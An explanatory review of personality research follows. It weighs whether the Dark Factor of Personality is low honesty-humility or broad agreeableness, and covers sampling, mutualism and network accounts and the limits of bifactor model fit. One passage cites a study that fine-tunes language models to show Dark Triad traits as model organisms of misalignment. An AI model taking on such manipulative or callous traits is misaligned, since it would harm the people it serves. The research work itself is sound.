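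### Honesty-humility and the Dark Triad

Honesty-humility is one of the six broad dimensions of the HEXACO model of personality. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee based the model on studies of which personality adjectives tend to go together in various languages. Honesty-humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. People at the low end flatter others to get favours, cheat when they can get away with it and feel entitled to privileges.

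Lee and Ashton (2004) gave questionnaires to 164 people and found that honesty-humility correlated -.72 with psychopathy, -.57 with Machiavellianism and -.53 with narcissism. If low honesty-humility were all that these traits shared, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their correlations with it. The products are .41 for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, .38 for psychopathy and narcissism, and .30 for Machiavellianism and narcissism. The corresponding average correlations in O'Boyle and colleagues' review are .46, .42 and .23, which is a close match for a sample of 164. However, the later review by Muris and colleagues put the correlation between psychopathy and Machiavellianism at .58, further above the predicted .41.

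Hodson, Book and colleagues (2018), a team that included Ashton and Lee, found a latent correlation of -.95 between honesty-humility and the common factor of the Dark Triad. A latent correlation is a model's estimate of how strongly two traits would correlate if the questionnaires contained no random error. Squaring it gives the shared variance, here about 90%. The team measured the dark traits with a single short questionnaire, so the result might have been specific to that questionnaire.

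Stefanek, Flakus and colleagues (2025), in *The dark core and honesty-humility*, repeated the comparison in Poland with longer questionnaires and 677 participants, most of them young women. The observed scores correlated -.71 and the latent factors -.91. They still concluded that the two were distinct, because only the dark factor predicted revengefulness when both were in the model.

This is weak evidence. The estimated effect of the dark factor was .32, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .65. The two predictors correlated at .91, which makes the uncertainty about what each contributes about 2.4 times as large as if they were unrelated, so the study could hardly separate them. In the plain scores, honesty-humility correlated more strongly with revengefulness (-.55) than any of the six dark scales. The model also fitted poorly on one standard index. The study's more solid result is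 that the two predictors are nearly identical, as Hodson and colleagues had found.

Other researchers have found less overlap between the common core and low honesty-humility. In a meta-analysis by Schreiber and Marcus (2020), honesty-humility loaded -.69 on the Dark Triad's common core, and HEXACO agreeableness loaded -.39. McLarnon and Tarraf (2021) found that honesty-humility was related at least as strongly to the distinct part of Machiavellianism as to the common core, which would be unexpected if low honesty-humility were the core itself.

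### Two meanings of agreeableness

In the Big Five, agreeableness is a broad dimension that runs from kindness to antagonism. In HEXACO, agreeableness is mostly about patience and forgiveness, and its low end includes a quick temper, which belongs to neuroticism in the Big Five. Sympathy falls mainly under a separate HEXACO dimension, emotionality.

Someone high in HEXACO honesty-humility won't cheat a business partner even if the partner would never notice, while someone high in HEXACO agreeableness will keep working with a partner who has been cheating a little. In a meta-analysis, the correlation between the two versions of agreeableness was .69, which is lower than many estimates of the correlation between D and low honesty-humility.

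| Part of broad agreeableness | In the short BFI-2 scale? | Closest HEXACO dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Yes | Emotionality |
| Affability, or not being quarrelsome | Yes | Agreeableness |
| Trust | Yes | Agreeableness |
| Morality, or not deceiving people | No | Honesty-humility |
| Modesty | No | Honesty-humility |

The BFI-2 is a widely used Big Five questionnaire with 60 short statements, 12 of them on agreeableness. It omits two of the five parts of agreeableness, the ones closest to honesty-humility, which longer Big Five questionnaires include. Researchers who use the BFI-2 will therefore find that agreeableness explains less of the variation in dark traits than honesty-humility does.

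Vize, Collison and colleagues (2020) tested the competing explanations in samples of 627 and 628 people. Broad measures of agreeableness accounted for nearly all of what the Dark Triad traits had in common, while the BFI-2 agreeableness scale accounted for less. Much of honesty-humility's apparent advantage over agreeableness therefore depends on which agreeableness questionnaire researchers use.

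Denissen, Soto and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement*, tried to add honesty-humility to the BFI-2 as a sixth scale. They wrote 24 new statements and kept those that overlapped least with the existing scales. The new scale measured dark traits and honesty-humility well, but it was not distinct enough from agreeableness, and they concluded that it worked best as one facet of agreeableness. This result carries some weight because the researchers had been cautiously optimistic that they could add a sixth scale. However, a direct comparison by Ashton and colleagues found that the HEXACO honesty-humility scale did not fit under any of the BFI-2's five dimensions.

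### How much of D is low honesty-humility

A common factor of three dark traits need not be the same as D, which covers many more. *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality* (Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues, 2021) compared D with low honesty-humility in four studies with more than 2,500 participants in total. The two shared 66% of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of .81.

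Whether that is high enough to call them the same trait depends on what kind of correlation it is. Suppose .81 were a correlation between plain scores with reliabilities of .85, meaning that 15% of the variance in each was random error. The usual correction for this error would raise the correlation to .81 / .85, or about .95, and the shared variance from 66% to 91%. There would then be little reason to treat them as separate traits.

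The published correlations between D and low honesty-humility are between latent factors, so they already exclude random measurement error. They were .80, .87, .82 and .63 in the four studies. Correcting them again would count the same error twice. About a third of the variance in D therefore appears to be something other than low honesty-humility.

Across the studies, D and honesty-humility shared between 40% and 76% of their variance. The lowest figure came from the study with the shortest D questionnaire, which had 16 statements. Shortness alone shouldn't lower a latent correlation, so the low figure probably reflects which statements the researchers used or how they modelled them. In the same study, D correlated .86 with callousness, one of the oldest candidates for the core. This means they shared 74% of their variance, more than the pooled figure for honesty-humility.

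No fixed correlation cutoff determines whether two measures capture one trait or two. Horsten and colleagues point out that foot length and body weight correlate .82 in males, though they are plainly different things. The comparison slightly overstates the point, since one of the studies they cite measured schoolchildren, who get heavier and grow longer feet as they age. But it does show why researchers must also check whether two highly correlated traits relate differently to other things.

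### What D predicts that its rivals do not

The usual check is incremental validity, or what a measure predicts beyond what other measures already predict. The 2021 studies looked for outcomes that D and honesty-humility should predict differently, given their definitions. D includes distrust and a lack of empathy, whereas low honesty-humility puts more emphasis on wanting wealth and status.

| Outcome | Correlation with D | Correlation with low honesty-humility |
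|---|---|---|
| Callousness | .86 | .54 |
| Distrust of others | .47 | .27 |
| Pretentiousness, or wanting admiration | .58 | .74 |
| Spiteful choices with real money | .13 | .19 |

The self-report results matched the researchers' predictions. D added 30% to the variance that honesty-humility explained in callousness and 16% in distrust, while honesty-humility added 31% to the variance that D explained in pretentiousness. In the money task, 313 people could reduce a stranger's payment, often at some cost to themselves. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that D would be more strongly related to these choices than low honesty-humility, but it was not, and neither trait explained anything beyond the other. Horsten and colleagues suggest that hurting a stranger whose reaction one can't see may not be very satisfying. They may be right, but the two definitions also differ most clearly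 on harming others for its own sake.

The successes are less impressive than their size suggests. Distrust and callousness, like the competitive jungle world view, are part of D by definition, so strong correlations with them provide little independent support. Also, any two measures that correlate below 1 differ in something, so researchers who look hard enough for differences will usually find some.

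A difference in how D and low honesty-humility develop over time would be harder to explain away. In one of the four studies, Horsten and colleagues reanalysed data that Zettler, Moshagen and Hilbig had collected from 1,261 people and, four years later, from 470 of them. To keep the comparison fair, they left each trait's own statements out of D when predicting that trait. D better predicted egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement, psychopathy and spitefulness. For example, it correlated .66 with later spitefulness, against .48 for low honesty-humility. Honesty-humility better predicted narcissism and self-interest.

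However, this analysis did not control for how spiteful each person already was in 2014, so it did not measure change. D could have predicted later spitefulness simply because the two were related all along. A test of development would compare how well D and honesty-humility predict who becomes more spiteful.

### Whether D is a blend of both rivals

Moshagen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with agreeableness in 2020, combining five questionnaires to measure it broadly. According to Horsten and colleagues' 2023 summary, D and low agreeableness shared about 40% of their variance. D improved predictions of dishonest behaviour, internet trolling and dark views of the world, while agreeableness explained an additional 39% of the variance in empathy.

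So D does better than honesty-humility on empathy, where agreeableness is strong, and better than agreeableness on dishonesty, where honesty-humility is strong. D might therefore be little more than the two older traits added together.

Scholz, Hilbig and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond (low) Agreeableness*, provide data that can test this. They measured D, honesty-humility and Big Five agreeableness in 3,396 people, and about six weeks later asked about seven traits that clinicians use in diagnosing personality disorders. These are the average shares of variance that each broad trait explained:

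| Clinical traits | Low agreeableness | Low honesty-humility | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings: callousness, hostility | 35% | 17% | 26% |
| Behaviour: manipulativeness, deceitfulness, attention-seeking | 19% | 29% | 23% |
| Beliefs: grandiosity, suspiciousness | 18% | 19% | 29% |

Scholz and colleagues conclude that D gives the most balanced coverage. They compared D with each rival separately, but their published correlations also make it possible to combine the rivals. D correlated -.70 with agreeableness (a) and -.73 with honesty-humility (h), and these correlated .55 with each other (r). The share of D that the two explain together is:

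(a² + h² − 2 × a × h × r) / (1 − r²) = (.49 + .53 − .56) / .70 ≈ .66

Agreeableness alone explains 49% of the variance in D and honesty-humility alone explains 53%. Together they explain about two thirds. The same correlations show that D explains about 7% of the variance in grandiosity beyond what these two traits explain, 5% in suspiciousness and 4% in callousness. It adds only 1% for deceitfulness and almost nothing for manipulativeness, so the two older traits are enough for those. D mostly adds information about how people see themselves and others, as expected from its definition.

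Defenders of agreeableness have gone further and claimed that D is the low end of agreeableness, if agreeableness is defined broadly enough. Vize, Miller and Lynam used 104 statements drawn from Big Five agreeableness scales and from the HEXACO scales for agreeableness, honesty-humility and altruism. Scores on these statements shared about 80% of their variance with D, and adding D did not improve predictions of aggression or crime. Horsten and colleagues (2023) gave the same statements, which they call AG+, to 1,156 people and found only 35% shared variance with D.

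Most of the gap comes from the difference in statistical models. Vize and colleagues fitted a single factor to the total scores of each scale. Horsten and colleagues fitted bifactor models to the individual statements, and when they did this with Vize's data, the shared variance fell from 80% to about 40%. They consider the bifactor result more accurate because the original model fitted poorly.

Even so, 35% seems too low. AG+ combines statements from agreeableness and honesty-humility, each of which shared about half its variance with D in Scholz's sample, so AG+ should share at least that much. The figure is probably low because the general factor in a bifactor model captures only what all the statements share. For AG+, that factor accounted for 45% of the common variance in a typical group of statements, compared with 74% for D. Some of what makes honesty-humility resemble D probably ended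 up in the specific factors, which the comparison left out. Horsten and colleagues reached the same conclusions with single-factor models, so the two constructs may well differ, but by less than 35% implies. The 66% from combining the two traits in Scholz's data seems a more plausible estimate.

D did add a great deal to AG+ in predicting some outcomes. For example, it explained a further 30% of the variance in exploitativeness and 45% in the competitive jungle world view. But on the exploitativeness scale, people report whether they are willing to profit at others' expense, which is close to the definition of D, and the jungle view is nearly interchangeable with D. The study did not measure behaviour, a limitation that Horsten and colleagues acknowledge.

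### What depends on the answer

Part of the dispute is only about names. Ashton and Lee wrote in 2001 that some researchers may prefer to treat honesty as "a large and peripheral element of a very broad Agreeableness factor". Defenders of D reply that AG+ can't be Big Five agreeableness because it correlates .57 with conscientiousness, and the five dimensions are supposed to be largely independent. That is a fair objection to the label, but it is irrelevant to whether AG+ and D are the same thing.

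Some of this disagreement has practical consequences. If D is only low honesty-humility, decades of HEXACO research apply to it directly, and researchers can measure it with an existing scale of 10 to 32 statements. If D is more than that, such a scale will miss part of what makes people callous or suspicious.

The accounts also differ on what would make people behave better. Earlier work by Hilbig and colleagues found that people low in honesty-humility exploit others because they are tempted, not because they fear being exploited first. Convincing them that everyone else is acting fairly should therefore change their behaviour little, whereas on the D account it should make at least some people behave better. An experiment testing this would be more informative than another comparison of questionnaires. Ideally the rival teams would design it together, since each has so far mostly reported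 results that favour its own trait.

Even if the common core is low honesty-humility, that would not show that it is a single cause. Ashton and Lee also arrived at honesty-humility through factor analysis, by finding that words such as "sincere", "fair" and "modest" tend to describe the same people. That pattern still needs an explanation, just as the correlations among the dark traits do.

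## The view that there is no single cause behind the correlations

In *HEXACO, Dark Personalities, and Brunswik Symmetry* (2020), Delroy Paulhus, who helped name the Dark Triad, and Klaiber agree that low honesty-humility covers narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. But they think Hodson and colleagues went too far in recommending that researchers measure honesty-humility instead of the triad. They argue that each of the four traits is supported by research in which self-reports, other people's reports and actual behaviour agree. They also warn that correlations are weaker when one measure is much broader than the other, so a broad scale is a poor tool for studying something specific.

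Paulhus and Klaiber also argue that a broad trait can't explain why the narrower traits it covers correlate, because it gets its meaning from them. They write, "The shell cannot mediate its constituents." This argument would be decisive if D were only a summary of the narrower traits, but it assumes this instead of showing it. Moshagen and colleagues think D causes those traits, as a virus causes a fever and cough without being made of them.

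Anyone who wants to do without D therefore needs another explanation of why the traits correlate. The best-developed alternatives come from research on intelligence.

### Traits made of parts

Narcissism has at least three parts, and only the antagonistic part, which includes entitlement and contempt for rivals, is obviously dark. The extraverted part includes assertiveness and a love of attention, and the neurotic part includes touchiness and a need for reassurance.

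Gojković, Dostanić and Đurić (2022), in *Structure of Darkness*, measured the antagonistic and extraverted parts of narcissism separately, as "rivalry" and "admiration", in 263 Serbian school and university students. Rivalry correlated .58 with psychopathy and .76 with taking pleasure in other people's pain, while admiration correlated .41 and .33 with them. The narcissism scale of the Short Dark Triad, a popular questionnaire, correlated .68 with admiration but only .34 with rivalry. How much narcissism overlaps with the other dark traits therefore depends on which part of it a questionnaire mostly measures. This may help explain why narcissism had the lowest loading in both versions of the triad factor.

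One common scheme similarly divides psychopathy into meanness, disinhibition and boldness (calmness under threat and social confidence). Meanness is close to everyone's idea of the common core. Boldness and disinhibition are not malevolent in themselves, and Moshagen and colleagues leave disinhibition out of D.

Poor self-control seems to be typical of psychopathy. Dinić, Costantini and colleagues (2025), in *The Short Dark Triad across 14 cultures*, analysed answers from 15,690 people and found three clusters of statements, one for each trait. The statement that was both central to psychopathy and consistent across cultures was about lack of control. For narcissism it was about having others confirm that one is special, and for Machiavellianism it was about keeping track of useful information. The most characteristic feature of each dark trait is apparently not one it shares with the others.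 The three clusters are weaker evidence that the traits are separate, because the questionnaire's developers designed it to have three scales.

Miller, Vize and colleagues (2019), in *A critical appraisal of the Dark Triad literature*, object to research that treats each of these traits as one thing, and to questionnaires that barely distinguish Machiavellianism from psychopathy. Researchers may therefore need to split some of the triad's traits and merge others, which is a problem for Paulhus as well as for the defenders of D. Miller, Vize and colleagues also criticize the use of convenience samples, the reliance on a single way of measuring, and statistics that hold the other traits constant and leave a remainder that is hard to interpret, such as the "better behaved" psychopaths in O'Boyle and colleagues' data.

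They also criticize researchers for not testing the traits against one another. In a sample of 150 people, a correlation of .17 is statistically significant and one of .15 is not. A careless researcher could report that psychopathy predicts some behaviour and narcissism doesn't, though the two correlations are nearly the same. Some of the evidence that the traits are distinct may come from comparisons like this.

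Splitting the dark traits into components does not by itself rule out a common cause. If every dark trait consists of antagonism plus something else, antagonism is the common cause, which is roughly what Miller, Vize and Lynam believe. The correlations can arise without a common cause only if different pairs of traits share different components.

### Many small causes

Suppose psychopathy is an equal mixture of callousness and boldness, narcissism of boldness and hunger for status, and Machiavellianism of hunger for status and callousness. Suppose the three ingredients are also uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any two traits then share one of their two ingredients, so every correlation is .50. The common-factor formula gives each trait a loading of √(.50 × .50 / .50), or about .71. These loadings indicate a fairly strong general factor, even though no ingredient is present in all three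 traits.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a version of this idea with a very large number of ingredients. In his sampling model, every mental test draws on many small, unrelated processes, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. For dark traits the small causes might be genes, habits, opinions or childhood experiences. If they are all equally important and each trait draws on them at random, the expected correlation between two traits is

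√(share of causes behind the first × share behind the second)

This has the same form as the common-factor model, where each trait's loading is the square root of its share of the causes. The correlations in O'Boyle and colleagues' review would appear if psychopathy drew on 84% of the causes, Machiavellianism on 25% and narcissism on 21%. Psychopathy would then dominate the triad factor only because it draws on more of the causes than the other two traits do.

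The sampling model has not been popular in intelligence research. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists the objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised: some very narrow tests load highly on g, some seemingly unrelated tests correlate more strongly than similar ones, and brain damage can impair one ability while sparing the rest. The objection about narrow tests applies to dark traits too. Callousness is a fairly specific trait, but it correlates so strongly with D that the sampling model would require it to draw on about three quarters of all the causes.

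Some evidence also suggests what the different pairs of traits share. *A Network Analysis Approach to Understanding Centrality and Overlap* (2024) covers 8,093 people in ten countries. Dinić and colleagues report that psychopathy overlapped with narcissism at a questionnaire statement about manipulative talk, and with Machiavellianism at one about clever manipulation. Though the statements differ, both seem to reflect the same tendency to manipulate others.

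### Traits that strengthen one another

Van der Maas and colleagues call their own alternative mutualism and explain it with a comparison to lakes. Suppose ecologists measure water quality, plant life and fish in many lakes and find that lakes that do well on one measure do well on the others. They would probably suspect that clear water helps plants, plants shelter fish, and so on, rather than propose a general factor of lake quality. In the same way, better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which make better use of memory.

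Similar loops are plausible for dark traits, though the examples here are not research findings. Someone who feels entitled may start to manipulate people, find that it works, and come to see them as tools. The victims may then retaliate, which reinforces the manipulator's cynicism about human nature and provides a reason for spite.

In the mathematical model, each trait grows towards a limit that depends on its own resources, K, and on the current levels of the other traits. K stands for whatever would set the level of that trait if it developed alone. With three traits that each raise the others with strength 0.2, growth stops when

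x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃

and likewise for x₂ and x₃. In matrix form this is x = (I − M)⁻¹K, where I is the identity matrix and M contains the strengths, with zeros on the diagonal. Solving for the first trait gives

x₁ = 1.11K₁ + 0.28K₂ + 0.28K₃

A trait's own resources thus count four times as much as those of each of the other traits. If the three resources are uncorrelated and equally variable, the weights of 4, 1 and 1 give each trait a variance proportional to 4² + 1² + 1² = 18. The first two traits have weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1, 4, 1, so their covariance is proportional to 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9. The correlation is 9/18, or .50, for every pair of traits.

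These correlations are the same as in the three-ingredient example, and one common cause with loadings of .71 would also produce them. But nothing in the mutualism model corresponds to D. Two people can have the same total score even though one started with strong resources for callousness and the other for entitlement.

When the reinforcement strength is reduced to 0.1, the correlations fall to .23. At 0.5 or more, the traits keep growing and never settle, a runaway that the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". Weaker reinforcement is enough when there are more traits, because each trait is reinforced by more of the others. With twelve traits, a strength of about 0.064 produces correlations of .50.

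Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities that reinforced one another with strength 0.05. The correlations between abilities were close to .50, and a one-factor model fitted well. The pattern held when the strengths varied and some were negative. This matters for dark traits because psychopathic impulsiveness presumably undermines Machiavellian planning. When they made reinforcement stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the simulated scores showed four group factors with a general factor above them. Dark traits could get their structure in the same way if statements about the same trait reinforce each other more than statements about different traits.

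Mutualism has had mixed success in intelligence research, where it began. It holds that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop, so the general factor should get stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor did strengthen slightly up to about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from older children having taken more subtests. The same test would be worth repeating for callousness, spite and entitlement in children, although the general factor could also strengthen because a common cause becomes easier to detect as children grow up.

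### Networks and their central nodes

Network analysis models the correlations without a general factor. Each score is a node, and a line between two nodes usually represents their partial correlation, the correlation that remains when all the other scores are held constant. Researchers who use networks often assume that the scores affect one another directly, as when poor sleep makes a depressed person tired. They then look for the most central node, which would be a natural target for treatment.

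Gojković and colleagues built such a network from eight scores, which were the three traits of the Short Dark Triad, admiration, rivalry and three kinds of empathy. The kinds of empathy were cognitive empathy (knowing what others feel), affective resonance (sympathizing with those feelings) and affective dissonance (having a feeling contrary to theirs, such as joy at their pain). As the researchers had predicted, dissonance was the most central node. Psychopathy and rivalry had a simple correlation of .58 but a partial correlation of only .08, and most of the connection between them ran through dissonance.

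However, dissonance came first only on closeness and betweenness, which depend on the shortest paths through the network. These measures make sense when something travels along the links, as with gossip or traffic, but nothing obviously travels along a partial correlation. Rivalry came first on strength, which is the sum of a node's links ignoring their signs. The published partial correlations add up to 1.18 for rivalry and 1.09 for dissonance, but many of the individual links have a margin of error of about .10 either way, so the order of the two is far from certain.

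Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to replicate the result with 318 adults recruited online. They used the Short Dark Triad and the same empathy questionnaire, and found these strengths:

| Node | Strength |
|---|---|
| Affective resonance | 1.21 |
| Psychopathy | 1.07 |
| Affective dissonance | 1.00 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.66 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 |

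Narcissism was the sixth node. The abstract nevertheless calls dissonance the "central empathic deficit connecting the traits", and the discussion presents this as a replication, although on these figures it is not one. Resonance, which came first here, had been the most redundant node in the Serbian network. The two networks aren't strictly comparable, because Lulla and colleagues did not measure rivalry, which had the strongest link with dissonance in the Serbian network.

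A separate analysis in the same paper gives dissonance more support. Lulla and colleagues used a form of regression that discards weak predictors, and dissonance best predicted the overall Dark Triad score, with a coefficient about three times that of resonance. The paper could fairly have described it that way. The same method predicted narcissism in new participants no better than guessing the average, which fits the view that the narcissism scale measures a lot of extraversion.

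Lulla and colleagues also built a larger network of 19 scores from 277 of the participants. Its most central node was a count of pumps in a game where people pump up a balloon for money and lose the money if it bursts. The network also included two other scores from the same game. A node can be central simply because the researchers included several versions of the same measurement, so centrality alone doesn't show that a node is the core of the dark personality.

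Centrality would be poor evidence of causation even with a better choice of nodes. Suppose rivalry and psychopathy both lead people to enjoy others' pain, and this enjoyment affects nothing else. Dissonance, which measures this enjoyment, would have strong links to both traits, but reducing it would change neither. The lines in these networks have no arrows, so a node with many causes looks the same as a node with many effects. Two independent causes of the same thing can also have a line between them, because holding their effect constant makes them correlate. In the three-trait example with correlations of .50, every partial correlation is .33 whether the traits reinforce one another or have a common cause.

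In *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, Dablander and Hinne (2019) tested whether a node's centrality indicates its causal influence. They simulated systems in which they knew every cause, built networks from the resulting data, and compared each node's centrality with its actual influence. The two were only weakly related for four of the five centrality measures. In a typical case with ten nodes, the rank correlation between betweenness and influence was .32. The exception was eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to links with other central nodes. Van Elteren, Quax and Sloot (2019) intervened on individual nodes in a different kind of simulated network and also found that centrality predicted the effects poorly.

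### Telling the explanations apart

Defenders of D can reply that one cause is simpler than many. If twelve traits can influence one another, there are 132 possible influences to estimate from only 66 correlations, while a single-factor model has just twelve loadings. Defenders can also cite the four-year study in which D and the dark traits changed together, and the finding that the specific traits add little once D is known.

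The four-year study is weak evidence against mutualism, since traits that reinforce one another would also rise together. A better argument, at least against Paulhus's position, is that almost none of the specific traits Hilbig and colleagues tested added much to D's prediction of selfishness. If narcissists and psychopaths were selfish for quite different reasons, some of those traits should have added a good deal. Mutualism is consistent with this result too, because if selfishness depends about equally on all the reinforcing traits, their total will predict it well and no single trait will add much.

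Experiments would be more informative. In the three-trait example, the explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes psychopathy by one unit:

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The common cause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common cause | Something specific to psychopathy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual reinforcement | Psychopathy's own resources | 1 | .25 | .25 |
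| Shared ingredients | Callousness | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing one trait in isolation is difficult. A training programme meant to reduce callousness might also weaken the beliefs that belong to D, and all the traits would then fall somewhat even if they had no effect on one another. Tracking when each trait changes would help distinguish the two explanations. Under mutual reinforcement, the targeted trait should change first and the others should follow over weeks or months, whereas a common cause should change them all at about the same time. Researchers could also target a different trait in each of several groups. If the change always spreads from the targeted trait to the others, a common cause becomes hard to defend.

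Such a study would have to be large. If a programme lowered psychopathy by half a standard deviation, which is optimistic, mutual reinforcement of this strength would lower the other two traits by an eighth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference that small with the usual 80% probability takes about 1,000 people in each of the treated and control groups. It is much easier to change one trait at a time in language models, as Lulla and colleagues did by fine-tuning them on personality questionnaires, but this can't show how the traits develop in people.

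## What a well-fitting general-factor model proves

The original evidence for D was a bifactor model of people's answers to 93 statements. Such a model fits well when the correlations it implies are close to the ones in the data. Very different processes can produce the same correlations, and a flexible model can closely fit data that arose in some other way, yet many researchers treat good fit as support for whatever the model describes. Psychologists who study mental disorders have argued about this for more than a decade, because most of them also use bifactor models for their own general factor, called p.

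### One set of correlations, several explanations

In a bifactor model, a person's score on statement i, which belongs to group k, is

scoreᵢ = gᵢ × G + sᵢ × Sₖ + remainderᵢ

G is the general factor, Sₖ is the factor specific to group k, and gᵢ and sᵢ are statement i's loadings on them. Because the factors are uncorrelated, two statements from different groups have a correlation of gᵢ × gⱼ, and two from the same group have a correlation of gᵢ × gⱼ + sᵢ × sⱼ.

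Suppose a model has nine statements in three groups of three, and each statement loads .6 on the general factor and .4 on its group's specific factor. Statements from different groups then correlate .6 × .6 = .36, and statements from the same group correlate .36 + .4 × .4 = .52.

The higher-order model needs two equations:

scoreᵢ = λᵢ × Fₖ + remainderᵢ

Fₖ = γₖ × G + √(1 − γₖ²) × Sₖ

Substituting the second equation into the first gives each statement a general loading of λᵢ × γₖ and a specific loading of λᵢ × √(1 − γₖ²). λᵢ cancels in the ratio of the two, so the ratio must be the same for every statement in a group. A higher-order model is therefore a bifactor model with this constraint added, so the bifactor model always fits at least as well before any penalty for its extra parameters.

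The nine statements happen to satisfy the constraint, so both models reproduce their correlations exactly. So do two models that have no general factor at all:

| Model | Values that give correlations of .52 and .36 | General factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Bifactor | General loadings .60, specific loadings .40 | Yes |
| Higher-order | Statements load .72 on their group factor, which loads .83 on the general factor | Yes |
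| Correlated factors | Statements load .72 on their group factor, and the group factors correlate .69 | No |
| Mutual reinforcement | Each score raises the others in its group with strength .161 and the rest with strength .048 | No |

A network of partial correlations would fit equally well, with links of .27 within groups and .05 between them. Any set of correlations can be rewritten as such a network unless some scores are perfectly redundant. Testing a million more people would not distinguish between the models, since they all predict the same correlations. Van Bork and colleagues (2017) reached the same conclusion about p. They argued that researchers should not expect to converge on one factor structure when several models are this similar, and that the true model may not be a factor model.

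### Omega hierarchical and explained common variance

Researchers who fit a bifactor model usually report two further numbers to show how strong the general factor is. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor. Explained common variance is the general factor's share of only the variance that all the factors explain together.

In the example, the general loadings add up to 5.4, the specific loadings in each group add up to 1.2, and each remainder has a variance of 1 − .36 − .16 = .48. That gives

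omega hierarchical = 5.4² / (5.4² + 3 × 1.2² + 9 × .48) = 29.16 / 37.80 ≈ .77

explained common variance = (9 × .36) / (9 × .36 + 9 × .16) = 3.24 / 4.68 ≈ .69

These numbers help a researcher decide whether to report a single total. About three quarters of the differences in total scores come from what all nine statements share, so the total isn't just a mixture of three unrelated scales. But both numbers are calculated from the loadings, so they assume a general factor exists. If the nine scores came from mutual reinforcement instead, a researcher who fitted a bifactor model would still report .77 and .69.

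Omega hierarchical also rises with the length of the questionnaire. With thirty groups of three statements instead of three groups, and the same loadings, it would be .97, while explained common variance would stay at .69. Suppose instead that 70 statements share only people's willingness to admit to unflattering things, and that each loads .3 on it. Omega hierarchical is then .87 and explained common variance is 1.00, although the "general factor" accounts for 9% of the variance in each answer.

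A recent dispute about personality disorder shows how easily evidence for using a total score can be confused with evidence for a single underlying entity. *The Total Score of the Level of Personality Functioning Scale* (2025) reports an omega hierarchical of .92 and an explained common variance of .84 for twelve subscales. It reasonably cites these values to justify using the total score. It adds that they are compatible with personality functioning being a "unitary entity", which is true, but they are also compatible with the alternatives.

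### Why bifactor models tend to win

The bifactor model usually fits best when researchers compare models. *Defining the p-factor*, which compares five theories of p, gives typical figures for 34 measures of mental disorder. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers often want at least .95, a one-factor model scored .857 and a bifactor model .921. The bifactor model had 34 more free parameters, which are numbers the software adjusts to match the data.

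Most fit indices penalize extra parameters, but real data contain small irregularities that no theory accounts for. Suppose three dark traits are correlated, with no general factor, but one narcissism statement is about manipulating people and so correlates unusually strongly with the Machiavellianism statements. A correlated-factors model has no parameter for this. A bifactor model can raise that statement's loading on the general factor and lower its loading on the specific one, so it fits the data more closely even though there is no general factor.

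Greene and colleagues (2019) simulated this situation in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* Fit indices that penalise extra parameters tended to favour the correlated-factors model when the data came purely from that model. Once the researchers added irregularities, the indices systematically favoured the bifactor model, even though the correlated-factors model was still essentially correct.

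Martina Bader and Morten Moshagen, who also both work on D, replied in 2022 that this was not a bias, because the indices had correctly identified the model closest to the data. Greene, Eaton and colleagues answered them in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality in Quantitative Psychopathology* (2022). They accept that the indices are mathematically correct, but say the bias lies in what researchers conclude from them. This seems logically right to me, because the model closest to the data can still have the wrong structure, as the simulations show.

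Some of the bifactor model's flexibility is unrelated to its number of parameters. Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, fitted several models to 1,000 data sets drawn at random from all possible ones. The bifactor model had a strong tendency to fit any of them, while a one-dimensional model with an additional free parameter had hardly any such tendency. Methodologists call this tendency fitting propensity. A good fit is weak evidence for a model that would have fitted almost any data.

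Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, repeated the exercise with 10,000 random sets of correlations among 16 scores, and compared only models with equal numbers of parameters. A bifactor model with three specific factors met their cutoff for good fit in 42% of the sets, and one with five specific factors did so in 30%. The first model fit more often because its three large specific factors can adjust 35 of the 120 correlations among the scores, whereas the five small ones can adjust only 18.

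This paper is also a reply to Bader and Moshagen, who ran a similar study with three million random matrices and found that the number of parameters explained nearly all the differences between models. Bonifay and colleagues object that Bader and Moshagen never held that number constant and left out every case in which any model failed to reach a solution, which was 62% of the cases with 16 scores.

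Neither side clearly wins the argument about D. Bonifay and colleagues consider it a limitation that Bader and Moshagen used only positive correlations, but dark traits do correlate positively, so such data are more relevant to D. Bonifay and colleagues also found that a model with five correlated factors was about as flexible as a variant of the bifactor model. Their cutoff for acceptable fit was very lenient, and hardly any random data would fit by the standards psychologists normally apply. The simulated irregularities are a more serious problem for D than the random matrices, because every real questionnaire has some irregularities.

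Poor fit can mislead as well. Reise and colleagues found that common fit indices routinely reject one-factor models even when treating the data as one-dimensional would barely distort the relations a researcher wants to estimate. In the dispute over whether D is just broad agreeableness, Horsten and colleagues set aside the higher, single-factor estimate of the overlap because that model fitted poorly, but poor fit alone is a weak reason to do so.

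### How p lost a specific factor

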